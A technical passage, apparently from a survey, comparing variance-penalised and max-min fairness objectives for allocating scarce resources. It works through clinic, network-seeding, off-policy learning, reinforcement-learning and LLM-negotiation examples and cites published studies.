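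They avoid the trap by keeping the principal's own profit in the objective. Profit has the same effect here as an average-benefit term would, because the principal earns nothing unless the agents produce something. They then compare adding a bonus for the agents' total output, which they call a welfare term, with adding a penalty on the variance of wealth across all three players. The table gives the results at the weight that produced the most total wealth, along with two simpler rules.

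| Principal's rule | Coin game: total wealth | Lowest | Variance | Building game: total wealth | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 3.4 | −0.2 | 4.7 | 134.5 | 17.7 | 736 |
| Fixed two-thirds share for agents | 45.5 | 11.2 | 17.9 | 180.7 | 38.3 | 946 |
| Profit plus output bonus | 43.0 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 189.9 | 31.5 | 1,381 |
| Profit minus variance penalty | 45.5 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 306.4 | 75.5 | 2,162 |

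In the coin game, the principal who cared only about profit almost stopped production, and the result had the lowest variance of the four. The output bonus restored production but did not depend on who held the wealth, so the poorest player had less than half as much as under the variance penalty.

In the building game, a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1 produced the highest total wealth, the highest wealth for the poorest player and the highest variance. Raising the weight to 1 cut the variance by about three quarters, but it also halved total wealth and cut the poorest player's wealth by more than half. Tłuczek and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and the game's results under the variance penalty differed widely between runs, so luck may explain part of the very high total.

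### A floor under every group

If the standard deviation between groups is σ and group i has weight $w_i$ in the average, then

$$b_i \ \ge\ \bar b - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-w_i}{w_i}}$$

The proof needs only the definition of variance. If group i is at or above the average, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let d be its shortfall. Weighted distances from the average add up to zero, so the other groups, whose weights add up to $1-w_i$, must be above the average by a mean of $w_i d/(1-w_i)$. They add least to the variance when they are all above it by exactly that amount. The variance is therefore at least

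$$w_i d^2 + (1-w_i)\left(\frac{w_i d}{1-w_i}\right)^2 = \frac{w_i d^2}{1-w_i}$$

and solving for d gives the inequality.

With four equally weighted groups, an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, no group can be below 82.7. Benefits of 82.7, 105.8, 105.8 and 105.8 reach this floor. With two equal groups, the floor is the average minus one standard deviation, which is exactly the lower benefit, so the two-group identity is a special case of this bound. The floor is lower for smaller groups, as the table shows for an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

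| Group's weight | Lowest possible benefit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 |
| 25% | 82.7 |
| 10% | 70 |
| 2% | 30 |
| 1% | 0.5 |

Under population weights, then, a low variance says almost nothing about how a minority of 1 per cent is doing.

For a fixed standard deviation, the guaranteed minimum benefit rises one point for every point of average benefit. With four groups of equal size and a standard deviation kept at or below 10, raising the average from 100 to 110 raises the guaranteed minimum from 82.7 to 92.7. An individual group can still lose. If all four groups start at 100, one could drop to 92.7 while the others rise to 115.8.

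The variance-penalised score contains a floor of its own. The average equals the score plus λσ². Substituting this into the inequality and taking the worst possible σ gives

$$b_i \ \ge\ \text{score} - \frac{1-w_i}{4\lambda w_i}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the allocation, so maximising the score also maximises the guarantee. At the clinic with λ = 0.005, the score of 87.5 guarantees each group at least 37.5 points, and B gets 50. For a group with 10 per cent of the weight, the guarantee at the same λ is 450 points below the score, which is too low to be useful on the clinic's scale.

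### Spare capacity and diminishing returns

Without a penalty, the clinic's benefits are (300, 0), and doubling the budget gives (600, 0). The slots are rival (a slot one group uses is lost to the other), and each extra slot gives a group the same benefit however many it already has. When a resource has both properties and the groups gain at different rates, maximising the average gives everything to the group that gains faster.

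This changes when there is spare capacity. If only 60 people in A and 30 in B can use a slot, the planner serves all 90 and both groups reach their maximum, (180, 30), as they would under leximin. But B gains only from slots that A can't use, so the result is (180, 20) with 80 slots and (150, 0) with 50.

Diminishing returns also help B. Suppose the patients who would gain most go first in each group, so that x slots give A $30\sqrt{x}$ points and the other 100 − x slots give B $10\sqrt{100-x}$. With all the slots, A would still get 300 points and B 100. But the first slot in B now adds 10 points, while the hundredth in A adds only 1.5. The planner moves slots to B until another slot is worth the same in either group:

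$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{x}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{100-x}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 90$$

Without a fairness term, the planner's allocation of 100 slots gives A 284.6 points and B 31.6, instead of 300 and 0. With 200 slots, A gets 180 and B gets 20, and their benefits rise to 402.5 and 44.7 points. Both groups gain 41 per cent, but the gap between them widens from 253 points to 358. Max-min would give each group 94.9 points from the original 100 slots, three times B's 31.6. Diminishing returns help B only if its first slot is worth more than A's last. If B's first slot added 1 point instead of 10, A would still get every slot.

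### Help that reaches several groups at once

Some resources can benefit one group without leaving less for another. A scrubber on a coal-fired power station removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, which cleans the air for everyone downwind, whichever group they belong to. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, estimated the effect of scrubbers at 459 US power stations on deaths among 2.2 million people with Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older people. They found that 99 per cent of installations were protective, but the quarter of postcode areas with the most poverty gained less than the others.

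Policies that maximised the total health gain produced larger benefits but a wider gap than a policy chosen for the smallest gap on the Pareto frontier, as in Viviano and Bradic's method. The fairer policy narrowed the gap partly by giving the less poor areas less. Kim and colleagues then required it to give those areas at least as much as the total-maximising policy could on a budget of 20 per cent of the cost of equipping every power station. To meet this requirement, the fairer policy needed a budget of at least 30 per cent of that cost, and its gap was wider than without the requirement.

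Maximising total benefit may not raise every group's benefit if a shared resource mainly helps one group. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, nearly every scrubber helped one group, but only 3.9 per cent helped the other. The total-maximising policy installed more scrubbers because the first group gained so much, and the second group ended up worse off.

### Spillovers through networks

Places in an information campaign are rival, since a planner can brief only so many people, but the information itself can pass between groups. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, model this with a direct gain β for each seed and a smaller gain γ for each contact of a seed. The expected benefit of group g is

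$$\alpha + \beta\pi_g + \gamma\Big[(n_g-1)\,p_g\,\pi_g + \sum_{f\ne g} n_f\, q_{gf}\,\pi_f\Big]$$

where α is the starting level, $\pi_g$ is the share of group g that the planner seeds, $n_g$ is the group's size, $p_g$ is the chance that two of its members know each other, and $q_{gf}$ is the chance that a member of g knows a member of f. If every $q_{gf}$ is above zero, an additional seed in any group raises the expected benefit of all groups.

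The size of the effect depends on how much the groups mix. Suppose groups A and B have 500 people each, and the contact rates are those Du and colleagues use in their simulations, which are 6 per cent within A, 2 per cent within B and 0.5 per cent between them. The direct gain is 1, the spillover is 0.3, the starting level is 0, and the planner chooses seeds at random within each group.

| Seeds | Placement | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
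|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All in A | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 100 | Half in each group | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| 200 | All in A | 3.99 | 0.30 |
| 200 | Half in each group | 2.15 | 0.95 |

Maximising the average puts every seed in A, because A's members have more contacts. B gains from A's seeds, but less than a third of what an equal split would give it. Doubling the number of seeds doubles both groups' benefits, and so doubles the gap between them. Even with equal seed rates, A gets more than twice as much as B. That gap nearly disappears in another version of the model, where a person's gain depends on the share of their contacts who are seeds, not the number. The small gap that remains exists only because some people have no contacts.

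Moving a seed out of a group, rather than adding one elsewhere, benefits that group only if the new seed has enough contacts there to make up for the lost direct gain. With these values, the new seed needs at least four more contacts in the group than the old one had. A youth worker who knows many of the young people in a hostel might have enough, but an average member of another group would not.

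Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, simulated the spread of HIV-prevention information through four real networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people, with 15 seeds in each. Maximising total reach left out almost everyone in the smallest sexual-orientation groups, and max-min lowered total reach by only 5 to 13 per cent in most cases. In simulated networks of 500 people, based on a region of California, maximising total reach did slightly better than max-min even for the gender group that was reached less. Tsang and colleagues think this was because the genders were well mixed and the total is easier to optimise. In the same networks, maximising total reach never reached one of the groups defined by region or ethnicity, and applying max-min by region lowered total reach by more than 28 per cent.

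Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019), in *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*, prove that maximising average reach can leave a worse-off group with no gain, even when a different choice of seeds would have helped it. The same is true of every generalised mean except max-min, in a family that runs from the average through the geometric mean to max-min. Their examples depend on ties, where helping either group gives the same score and the planner happens to help the better-off one. A sensible tie-breaking rule would avoid those cases, but not the clinic's (300, 0), which doesn't come from a tie.

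Information spread also has diminishing returns, because seeds with overlapping contacts reach some of the same people. Computer scientists call this property submodularity. *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that it lets an algorithm that adds the best seed at each step achieve at least about 63 per cent of the highest possible reach. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that spread within any one group is submodular, but the max-min objective is not.

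In an example from Tsang and colleagues, two groups have two members each, and one person in each group already has the information. Informing one more person still leaves one group with only half its members informed, so the max-min objective doesn't improve, and a step-by-step algorithm has no basis for choosing anyone. Informing both remaining people would reach everyone in both groups. Average reach rises with each person informed, so adding it to the objective lets the algorithm improve from the first step.

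Helping the worst-off can also raise the average. Fish and colleagues tested a simple method that repeatedly seeds whoever is currently least likely to hear the information. On three networks, it appeared to achieve higher average reach than TIM+, an algorithm designed to maximise average reach, though it was about ten times slower on a network of 1,133 people. Fish and colleagues suggest that TIM+ wastes some seeds on people the information would have reached anyway. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) also reports good average reach from a method that targets the worst-off. An exact maximiser of average reach would do at least as well as either method, so neither result means that max-min is the better objective for average reach.

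### Policies with shared parameters

Many algorithms don't set each group's share directly. They adjust a few numbers, such as the weights in a scoring rule, and each number affects every group. Write θ for these numbers and $\nabla b_i$ for the gradient of group i's benefit, which lists how fast that benefit rises as each number increases. If the planner takes a small step of size η in the direction that raises the average fastest, group i's benefit changes by about

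$$\eta\,\nabla b_i\cdot\nabla\bar b \;=\; \eta\Big[\,w_i\,\|\nabla b_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\ne i} w_j\,\nabla b_i\cdot\nabla b_j\Big]$$

Group i gains when its gradient has a positive inner product with the average gradient. Its own contribution to that inner product is never negative, so it loses only if the other groups' gradients oppose its own strongly enough to outweigh that contribution.

Suppose the clinic can send more appointment reminders or give more weight to a blood test when it ranks patients. One more unit of reminders adds 2 points to each group. One more unit of weight on the test adds 3 points to A and takes 1 point from B. With equal group weights, the average rises by 2 for reminders and by 1 for the test, so the planner increases both in proportion to those gains. The inner product for B is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so B gains. If reminders added only half a point to each group, the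 inner product for B would be 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = −0.75, and the same method would raise the average but leave B worse off.

The formula also covers the original clinic, where the only number to adjust is how many slots A gets. One more slot for A raises the average but takes a point from B, so B's product is negative everywhere. When a policy starts with improvements available that help both groups, a planner who keeps raising the average eventually runs out of them. If the numbers can move freely, the average's gradient is zero where the average is highest, so two groups' gradients there are either both zero or exactly opposed. Keeping the average term can also improve a trained policy's results on held-out data, but this statistical effect does not require the groups' gradients to agree.

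### Close-knit benefits and chain connection

Rawls considered two related conditions in section 13 of *A Theory of Justice*. People's prospects are close-knit if changing one person's always changes everyone else's. They are chain-connected if raising the lowest position also raises every position between it and the highest. Neither condition alone guarantees that an average-benefit term helps every group. The original clinic is close-knit, because moving a slot changes both groups' benefits, but B loses whenever A gains. With a ceiling on B's benefit, the clinic is no longer close-knit, because A can gain or lose while B stays at 20.

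Chain connection matters only when a gain for the best-off group also helps the worst-off. Spillovers, shared resources and shared parameters can each make this happen. Rawls thought both conditions plausible in a well-run society but said that his principle did not depend on them. Neither condition implies that the worst-off gain the most, and showing that would take evidence from real programmes.

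In an example from Fish and colleagues, three of four people gain and no one loses, but the gap between two pairs widens. Person 1 already has a piece of information and may pass it to person 2, who may pass it to persons 3 and 4. Each attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so the four people's chances of having the information are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.04. The planner can give the information directly to one more person. Person 2 is the best choice under both average reach and max-min across individuals, and choosing them changes the chances to 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean for persons 3 and 4 rises from 0.04 to 0.2, but the mean for persons 1 and 2 rises from 0.6 to 1, so the gap between the pairs grows from 0.56 to 0.8. If the planner instead applies max-min to the two pairs as groups, the best choice is person 3, which gives the pairs means of 0.6 and 0.52 and nearly closes the gap.

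Objectives that favour equality can widen a gap between groups too. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) studies the alpha-fairness family of welfare functions. In its example, three communities of 100 people each start with 30, 70 and 80 per cent informed. The planner moves one seed from the middle community to someone who knows members of both the lowest and the highest. The shares become 34, 60 and 86 per cent, so the gap between the lowest and highest grows from 50 to 52 percentage points.

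After the move, 180 people still have the information, but the gap between the highest and lowest communities grows from 50 percentage points to 52. Every welfare function that meets five standard conditions ranks the second allocation higher. So does max-min, because the lowest community gains, and so does the variance-penalised objective at any λ above zero, because the average stays the same and the variance falls slightly. The move breaks chain connection, since the top and bottom communities gain while the middle one loses. The middle community's 10-point loss is a stronger objection than the slightly wider gap, but a measure based only on the highest and lowest communities does not record it.

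Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that this conflict cannot arise if no links connect the communities, and they did not see it in the networks they simulated. One simulation modelled landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska, using interviews to estimate the contacts among 5,940 people in 16 communities. As they made the welfare function more averse to inequality, the gap between the highest and lowest communities fell from 26 per cent to 4 per cent, and the loss of total reach rose from 5 per cent to 36 per cent. With a larger budget, this loss fell but the gap generally grew, though it grew less when the welfare function was more averse to inequality.

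## Training allocation policies under each objective

The clinic's planner knows how many points a slot adds to each group's benefit, but real planners estimate these figures from samples, and many then train a policy on past records or in a simulation. Sampling error distorts both objectives, especially when some groups are small. Learning a policy by trial and error is also difficult because the lowest benefit often stays the same when an allocation improves, and the variance is zero when nobody receives anything.

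### Estimates from small groups

Suppose a housing programme serves three groups, and 30 per cent of each keep their home for a year. The planner estimates the three rates from samples of 1,000, 1,000 and 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but with equal group weights the measured variance averages about 0.001. The group of 50 accounts for 91 per cent of this measured variance because its estimate has a standard error of 0.065, against 0.014 for the other two. The lowest of the three estimates averages 0.27 instead of 0.30. The small group has the lowest estimate in 45 per cent of samples and the highest in another 45 per cent.

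Under max-min, only the group with the lowest estimate has any weight, so the planner would give the small group complete priority in 45 per cent of samples and none in the rest, although all three groups do equally well. Under the variance penalty, weights change more gradually. At λ = 5, a group's weight falls to zero when its rate is 0.1 above the average. The small group should have a weight of 0.33, but it gets 0.48 if its estimate is one standard error too low and 0.19 if it is one standard error too high. With population weights, the same errors move its weight only between 0.01 and 0.04, but a real disadvantage of that size would have just as little effect.

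Sampling error also makes the policy a planner picks look better than it is, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured this effect in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* by comparing 36 prompts (written instructions for a language model) for detecting toxic comments about eight identity groups. The best prompt raised the lowest group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average.

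The minimum can also understate progress. In a test across six languages, one prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points for Amharic, which started lowest. The lowest accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, because German became the lowest. A planner who compares many allocation policies by their lowest group benefit faces both problems. Tracking the group that started lowest, as well as the minimum, helps with the second.

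Lum and colleagues correct the measured variance by subtracting the average squared standard error and replacing any negative result with zero. The subtraction alone gives the right answer on average, but replacing negative results with zero brings back some of the error, a little under half of it in the housing example.

Confidence intervals for the variance need a further correction. Analysts often compute them with the bootstrap, which redraws people from the sample many times and recomputes the result each time. Each redraw adds a second round of sampling noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much from each recomputed variance. In their simulations with 100 groups averaging 50 people, 95 per cent intervals using the single correction contained the true variance in 60 to 68 per cent of runs when the groups differed, and in none when the groups were equal. With the double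 correction, the intervals contained it in at least 93 per cent of runs in every case.

These corrections help a planner decide whether a gap exists, but they may not change the chosen policy. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's variance does not change their ranking. The ranking can change only if some policies have noisier estimates than others.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls hardest on small groups. *MESD* (2026) measures how stable the explanations of a model's predictions are across groups, and uses shrinkage to steady the scores of small groups. In a common version, a group of n people keeps a fraction n/(n + 100) of its distance from the mean. If the group of 50 had an observed rate of 0.20 and the mean were 0.30, its shrunken estimate would be 0.27. This protects the planner from a false alarm if the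 low rate is due to chance, but if the true rate were 0.20, it would hide two thirds of the group's disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring estimation error leads analysts both to mistake random fluctuation for bias and to overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

A similar problem arises when the mix of groups in the training data differs from the mix that the policy will serve. Reweighting people to match the true mix corrects this, but may give a few members of a small group very large weights. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) recommends partial reweighting, which helps most when the mismatch is severe and the minority sample is small. In one experiment, a method with a fairness constraint beat ordinary training by 1.4 percentage points. Ordinary training with partial reweighting then beat the fairness method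 by 1.3 points, so the constraint's apparent benefit had come from correcting the mix. To find out whether a variance penalty helps, a planner therefore needs a baseline with sensible group weights.

### A moderate penalty can beat the extreme

Because the lowest estimate is so noisy, a planner who cares only about the worst-off group may serve it better by keeping some weight on the average. The clearest evidence comes from data compression rather than allocation. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (Xu, Yang and Wood, 2026) studies a standard method for compressing data into a few numbers per person. A single compression may suit some groups better than others. The paper defines a group's regret as its extra error compared with the best compression for that group alone, and minimises the average error plus λ times the largest regret. As λ grows without limit, the objective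 becomes pure minimax, which is max-min with regrets in place of benefits.

They applied it to activity records from 6,055 people who wore wrist monitors for a US health survey. Each record had 288 readings, one for every five minutes of the day, which the method compressed to two numbers. They fitted the method on 80 per cent of participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 30 random splits. The table gives median changes compared with ordinary compression for four equally weighted age groups.

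| Objective | Cut in largest regret, training data | Cut in largest regret, held-out data | Rise in average error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 22.72% | 18.54% | 0.053% |
| λ = 0.4 | 39.82% | 24.89% | 0.180% |
| Pure minimax | 41.52% | 23.25% | 0.243% |

Pure minimax did best on the data used to fit it but was 1.6 points worse than λ = 0.4 on new people. This difference is small, and the 30 splits overlap, so they are not independent tests.

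A simulation by Xu and colleagues produced a much larger effect. It had one group of 135 people and one of 15, and the average weighted them by size. Ordinary compression, which ignored fairness, gave a largest regret of 2.85, and a small penalty lowered it to 2.72. Pure minimax, which aims to minimise the largest regret, raised it to 4.13 because it fitted the noisy sample of 15 too closely. When the two groups counted equally in the average, ordinary compression did worst, at 4.35, and larger penalties lowered the regret to about the minimax level. The benefit of a moderate penalty therefore depended on giving more weight to the larger, better-measured group.

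This evidence is about sampling error and applies to allocation only by analogy. No one in the study competes for a limited supply, and the penalty is on the largest regret, not the variance.

### Learning from past decisions

Planners often want to learn a better policy from records of decisions made under an old one, which is called off-policy learning. The records include each person's outcome under the decision they received, but not under any other decision. A planner can predict the missing outcomes with a model, reweight the recorded ones, or combine the two methods. Reweighting gives each person a weight of one over the chance that the old policy would have made the same decision. If a lender approved 5 per cent of the applicants in some group, each approved applicant counts for 20, so estimates are especially noisy for groups that rarely got the resource.

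*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) introduced an early neural-network method for training fair allocation policies. The method can maximise either the lowest group benefit or the average benefit minus a penalty on the gap between groups. With no budget limit, a policy that uses group membership can treat everyone who would gain, and Frauen and colleagues prove that one policy then achieves both the highest average and the highest minimum. The two goals conflict only when the policy must ignore group membership. To enforce this, the method trains one network to represent people in a way that makes their group hard for a second network to predict.

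They tested the method on simulated credit data for 3,000 people, about 30 per cent of them in the smaller group. The first policy in the table had access to the true outcome of every decision, while the other three used a model to predict missing outcomes.

| Policy | Average benefit | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group membership, no fairness term | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
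| Ignores group membership, no fairness term | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Ignores group membership, gap penalty of 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Ignores group membership, max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When the policy could not see group membership, the smaller group lost almost all its benefit. Max-min restored that benefit, but did not raise it above the level reached by the policy that could see the groups, and it halved the larger group's benefit. The gap penalty was too weak to equalise the groups' benefits. With shares of 30 and 70 per cent, the average minus 0.7 times the gap equals the lower benefit, so a penalty of 0.7 would have matched max-min. The gap penalty was also more sensitive to the estimation method. With the other two methods, the smaller group got only 0.32 to 0.34 under the gap penalty, while the max-min results stayed the same.

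Frauen and colleagues also used data from Oregon, which in 2008 offered free health insurance to about 30,000 uninsured low-income adults. They trained policies to choose whom to insure to keep medical costs down. Among policies that ignored sex, max-min raised men's benefit from 0.093 to 0.100 and lowered women's from 0.160 to 0.157. Those changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the gap penalty changed nothing.

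The paper's theoretical guarantee limits how far a policy's true score can fall below its estimated score. For max-min, this limit grows in proportion to one over the smallest group's share of the population, and for the gap penalty it is at least twice as large. In the housing example, where the smallest group is 50 people out of 2,050, the factor for max-min is 41. The guarantee also applies only above a minimum sample size, which is about 9,700 people with three groups, a smallest share that low and a 5 per cent allowance for error in the measured shares.

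### A central allocator that learns over time

When benefits build up over many rounds, a planner can train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy tries allocations, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts to earn more. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, combine this with a central allocator, an arrangement that also appears in ride-pooling. Each agent, such as a driver or a household, estimates the long-run value of every action open to it. The allocator then solves an integer programme that gives each agent one action without exceeding the supply. The objective is

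$$(1-\beta)\times\text{total benefit}\;-\;\beta\times\text{variance of benefit across agents}$$

For n agents, this is the variance-penalised objective with λ = β/((1 − β)n), applied to individuals instead of groups.

The planner has to turn the objective into a reward at every training step, which is harder for max-min than for the variance-penalised objective. Suppose three agents have accumulated benefits of (2, 2, 5), and the allocator gives one more unit to the first. The minimum is still 2, so the max-min reward is zero. The reward becomes positive only when the second agent also gains, and training then has to credit the earlier step too. Most steps in a long run give no positive reward.

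The variance falls from 2 to 1.56 at the first step, and the reward splits into a part for each agent:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big[(z_i-\bar z)^2-(z_i'-\bar z')^2\Big]$$

$z_i$ is agent i's benefit before the step, $\bar z$ is the average, and the primes mark values after the step. Each agent needs to know only its own benefit and the average. The reward signal is frequent but can be odd. In the example, the three rewards are 0.30, −0.26 and 0.41. The third agent gets the largest reward for doing nothing, because the average moved towards it. The second agent gets a negative reward because it is now further behind.

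The variance reward can also discourage a policy from giving out anything at the start. If four agents all have zero, the variance is zero, and giving one of them a unit raises it to 0.19. When β is above 0.84, that increase outweighs the extra benefit, so a policy that looks only one step ahead learns to give out nothing. Kumar and Yeoh avoid this with warm starts, which give every agent a small random benefit before the first step. If the agents start at 2.7, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.3, giving a unit to the lowest raises the variance by only 0.01, while giving it to the highest raises it by 0.31. The penalty for giving to the lowest agent is now small, and the difference between recipients lets the policy learn which one is better.

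The second device is past discounting. When the planner measures benefit as a rate, such as the share of rounds in which an agent got something, an early allocation changes the rate a lot and a late one hardly at all. Kumar and Yeoh therefore multiply each agent's accumulated benefit by a number just below 1, usually 0.995, before adding the new benefit. A benefit from 200 steps ago counts for 37 per cent of its original value. They say that discounting also shrinks the warm starts to nearly nothing by the end of a run, but at 0.995, 61 per cent of the starting amount remains after 100 steps.

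Discounting also changes which allocations count as fair. If a step were a week, a benefit from five years ago would count for 27 per cent of its original value, so a group's long period of neglect would largely drop out of the total. The alternative is to count all past benefits in full. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) argues that fairness over time depends on history, using the example of a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers who come and go. The server cannot share fairly without knowing who has already had one. But according to *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), keeping the full total can make the problem too large to compute over long periods, and discounting is a practical compromise.

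Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to rewards that depend on history because the same action in the same situation then earns different rewards at different times. This breaks an assumption behind many convergence guarantees. Their method uses alpha fairness to weight each agent according to its expected future benefit. At α = 1, an agent with an expected benefit of 10 gets about four times the weight of one with 40, and at α = 2 about sixteen times. In two simulated games about sharing a common resource, the method produced a higher total than the corresponding algorithms that maximise the total directly.

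### DECAF's results

Kumar and Yeoh train their agents in three ways. Joint optimisation trains one model to predict the weighted sum of benefit and fairness. Split optimisation trains a separate model for each, and the allocator combines their predictions when it chooses an allocation. Fair-only optimisation keeps an existing model of benefit and trains only the fairness model. The last two let the planner change the fairness weight β after training. Kumar and Yeoh prove that with perfect estimates and a one-step horizon, raising β under split optimisation never makes the chosen allocation less fair.

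They tested the methods in five simulated environments.

| Environment | What the agents do | Why equal benefit is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew | Ten agents collect three resources | Each resource makes its owner faster, and four agents start ahead |
| Job | Four agents on a grid share one job | The agent holding the job has to move away |
| JobAlloc | The same job, without the grid | Each handover costs a step in which nobody works |
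| Plant | Five agents gather parts to build units | Some agents need more parts than others |
| BiasedDM | Five agents compete for one resource per step | The planner gains five times as much from agent 5 as from agent 1 |

The comparison methods were FEN and SOTO. In FEN, each agent switches between acting fairly and acting selfishly. The researchers trained SOTO with alpha fairness and with a generalised Gini objective, which adds up all benefits but gives the lowest the most weight. The next table compares the Gini version of SOTO with the split policy. The lowest benefit in BiasedDM is a share of steps, so it cannot exceed 0.2.

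| Environment | Split policy: lowest benefit | Split policy: total | SOTO (Gini): lowest benefit | SOTO (Gini): total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobAlloc | 22.21 | 95.81 | 10.62 | 90.92 |
| Job | 18.13 | 88.63 | 4.9 | 80.57 |
| Plant | 15.98 | 99.38 | 4.08 | 43.84 |
| Matthew | 8.86 | 108.1 | 1.69 | 43.02 |
| BiasedDM | 0.12 | 63.65 | 0.15 | 60.24 |

In JobAlloc, a run lasts 100 steps and sharing the job between four agents takes at least three handovers, so the highest total when every agent gets a share is 97 and the highest possible minimum is 24. The split policy came close to both. FEN reached a total of 99.89 but left at least one agent with nothing. In Job, the alpha-fair version of SOTO finished with a total of zero and a variance of zero, the degenerate outcome that warm starts are meant to prevent.

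BiasedDM is the exception, as the split policy had a lower minimum there than any of the comparison methods, but a higher total. The three training methods also made different trade-offs. In Matthew, joint optimisation reached a total of 140 with a minimum of 3.64, while the split policy's total was 32 points lower and its minimum was 8.86. Fair-only optimisation sometimes did worse than the other two, probably because a high β led the agents into situations that the fixed benefit model had not been trained on.

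The comparison with FEN and SOTO favours DECAF in some respects. Kumar and Yeoh trained DECAF on variance and picked β with a formula that includes variance, but they didn't train FEN or SOTO on it, so DECAF's lower variance is unsurprising. Its higher minimum is more impressive, since SOTO's Gini objective is closer to max-min than a variance penalty is. However, FEN and SOTO come from settings without a central allocator, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them, although they also gave them five times as many training steps. The agents are simulated individuals, not protected groups, so this variance is not the between-group variance.

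Kumar and Yeoh also trained DECAF policies on max-min. Agents share a reward whenever the minimum rises, and the agents that were at the bottom and improved get a larger share. The policies used the same warm starts and discounting as for variance. They offered a good range of trade-offs between total and minimum, and often beat FEN and SOTO on both. The paper presents these results as charts and does not compare the minimum reached by max-min training with that reached by variance training. DECAF is therefore evidence that either objective can train a workable policy, but it does not show which one does more for the worst-off agent.

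### Language models as allocators

A planner can also leave the division to language models. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate over hospital resources such as intensive-care beds, ventilators and nursing hours for eight patients. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, open-weight models from 2024. One agent in each pair received texts on an ethical framework, and the other received either no framework or instructions to discriminate. After three rounds, each agent proposed a final allocation. The researchers scored each patient by the share of their clinical needs met, then calculated the minimum and variance of these scores.

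The table gives results for the agent with a framework when it negotiated with the neutral agent.

| Framework | Lowest patient score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.0083 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.0140 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.0224 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.0291 |
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.0363 |

The five frameworks rank in the same order on both measures. The two measures differ slightly on the neutral agent's own proposals. Its allocations had a lower variance when its partner followed care ethics than when its partner was egalitarian (0.0210 against 0.0346), but also a lower minimum (0.525 against 0.573).

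The agent with Rawlsian texts came fourth on the Rawlsian measure. Reading an argument for helping the worst-off did not make it good at finding the allocation that does so, a small optimisation problem that an integer programme could solve directly. Its lowest patient score fell from 0.668 to 0.593 when it faced the discriminating agent, whose proposals had a minimum of 0.061.

These scores are for individual patients, not groups. The scale is also crude, because any positive amount of a resource counts as meeting the need. A patient who needs twenty hours of nursing and gets one scores the same as a patient who gets all twenty.

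## Evidence from health, housing, refugee and training programmes

Most tests of these objectives on public programmes have been computer simulations. Researchers take records from a real programme, use a model to estimate what would have happened to each person under a different decision, and compare competing rules on the results. For job training, school class sizes and cash transfers, the records come from randomised trials, which makes the estimates more trustworthy, although even in those trials nobody allocated the resource using the rule being tested.

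### Coaching for people with diabetes

*New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2024) simulates a programme that coaches people with type 2 diabetes through a phone app. Staff can contact only some patients each month, and patients they don't contact are more likely to drop out permanently. The simulated patients are divided into six groups by sex and age band. A group's benefit is the share of its members who have healthy blood sugar after a year.

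The researchers compared max-min, maximum Nash welfare (the largest product of group benefits) and a policy that maximises the total. They also tested two rules of thumb, close to current practice, that give priority to patients who have high blood sugar now. With the same budget, the rules of thumb raised the number of patients with healthy blood sugar by about 5 per cent, and the three optimised policies could double that gain. Under max-min, the Gini coefficient for inequality between the six groups was little more than a quarter of its level under the total-maximising policy, and the total was only slightly lower. The Gini coefficient can fall because the best-off groups lose or because the worst-off gain, so it doesn't show how much the lowest group gained.

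The loss under max-min looks larger when measured in staff time. To bring 200 of 300 patients to a healthy level, the programme needed about 30 contacts a month under the total-maximising policy or Nash welfare, and about 45 under max-min. Extra contacts add few healthy patients at that point, so making up a small loss takes many contacts.

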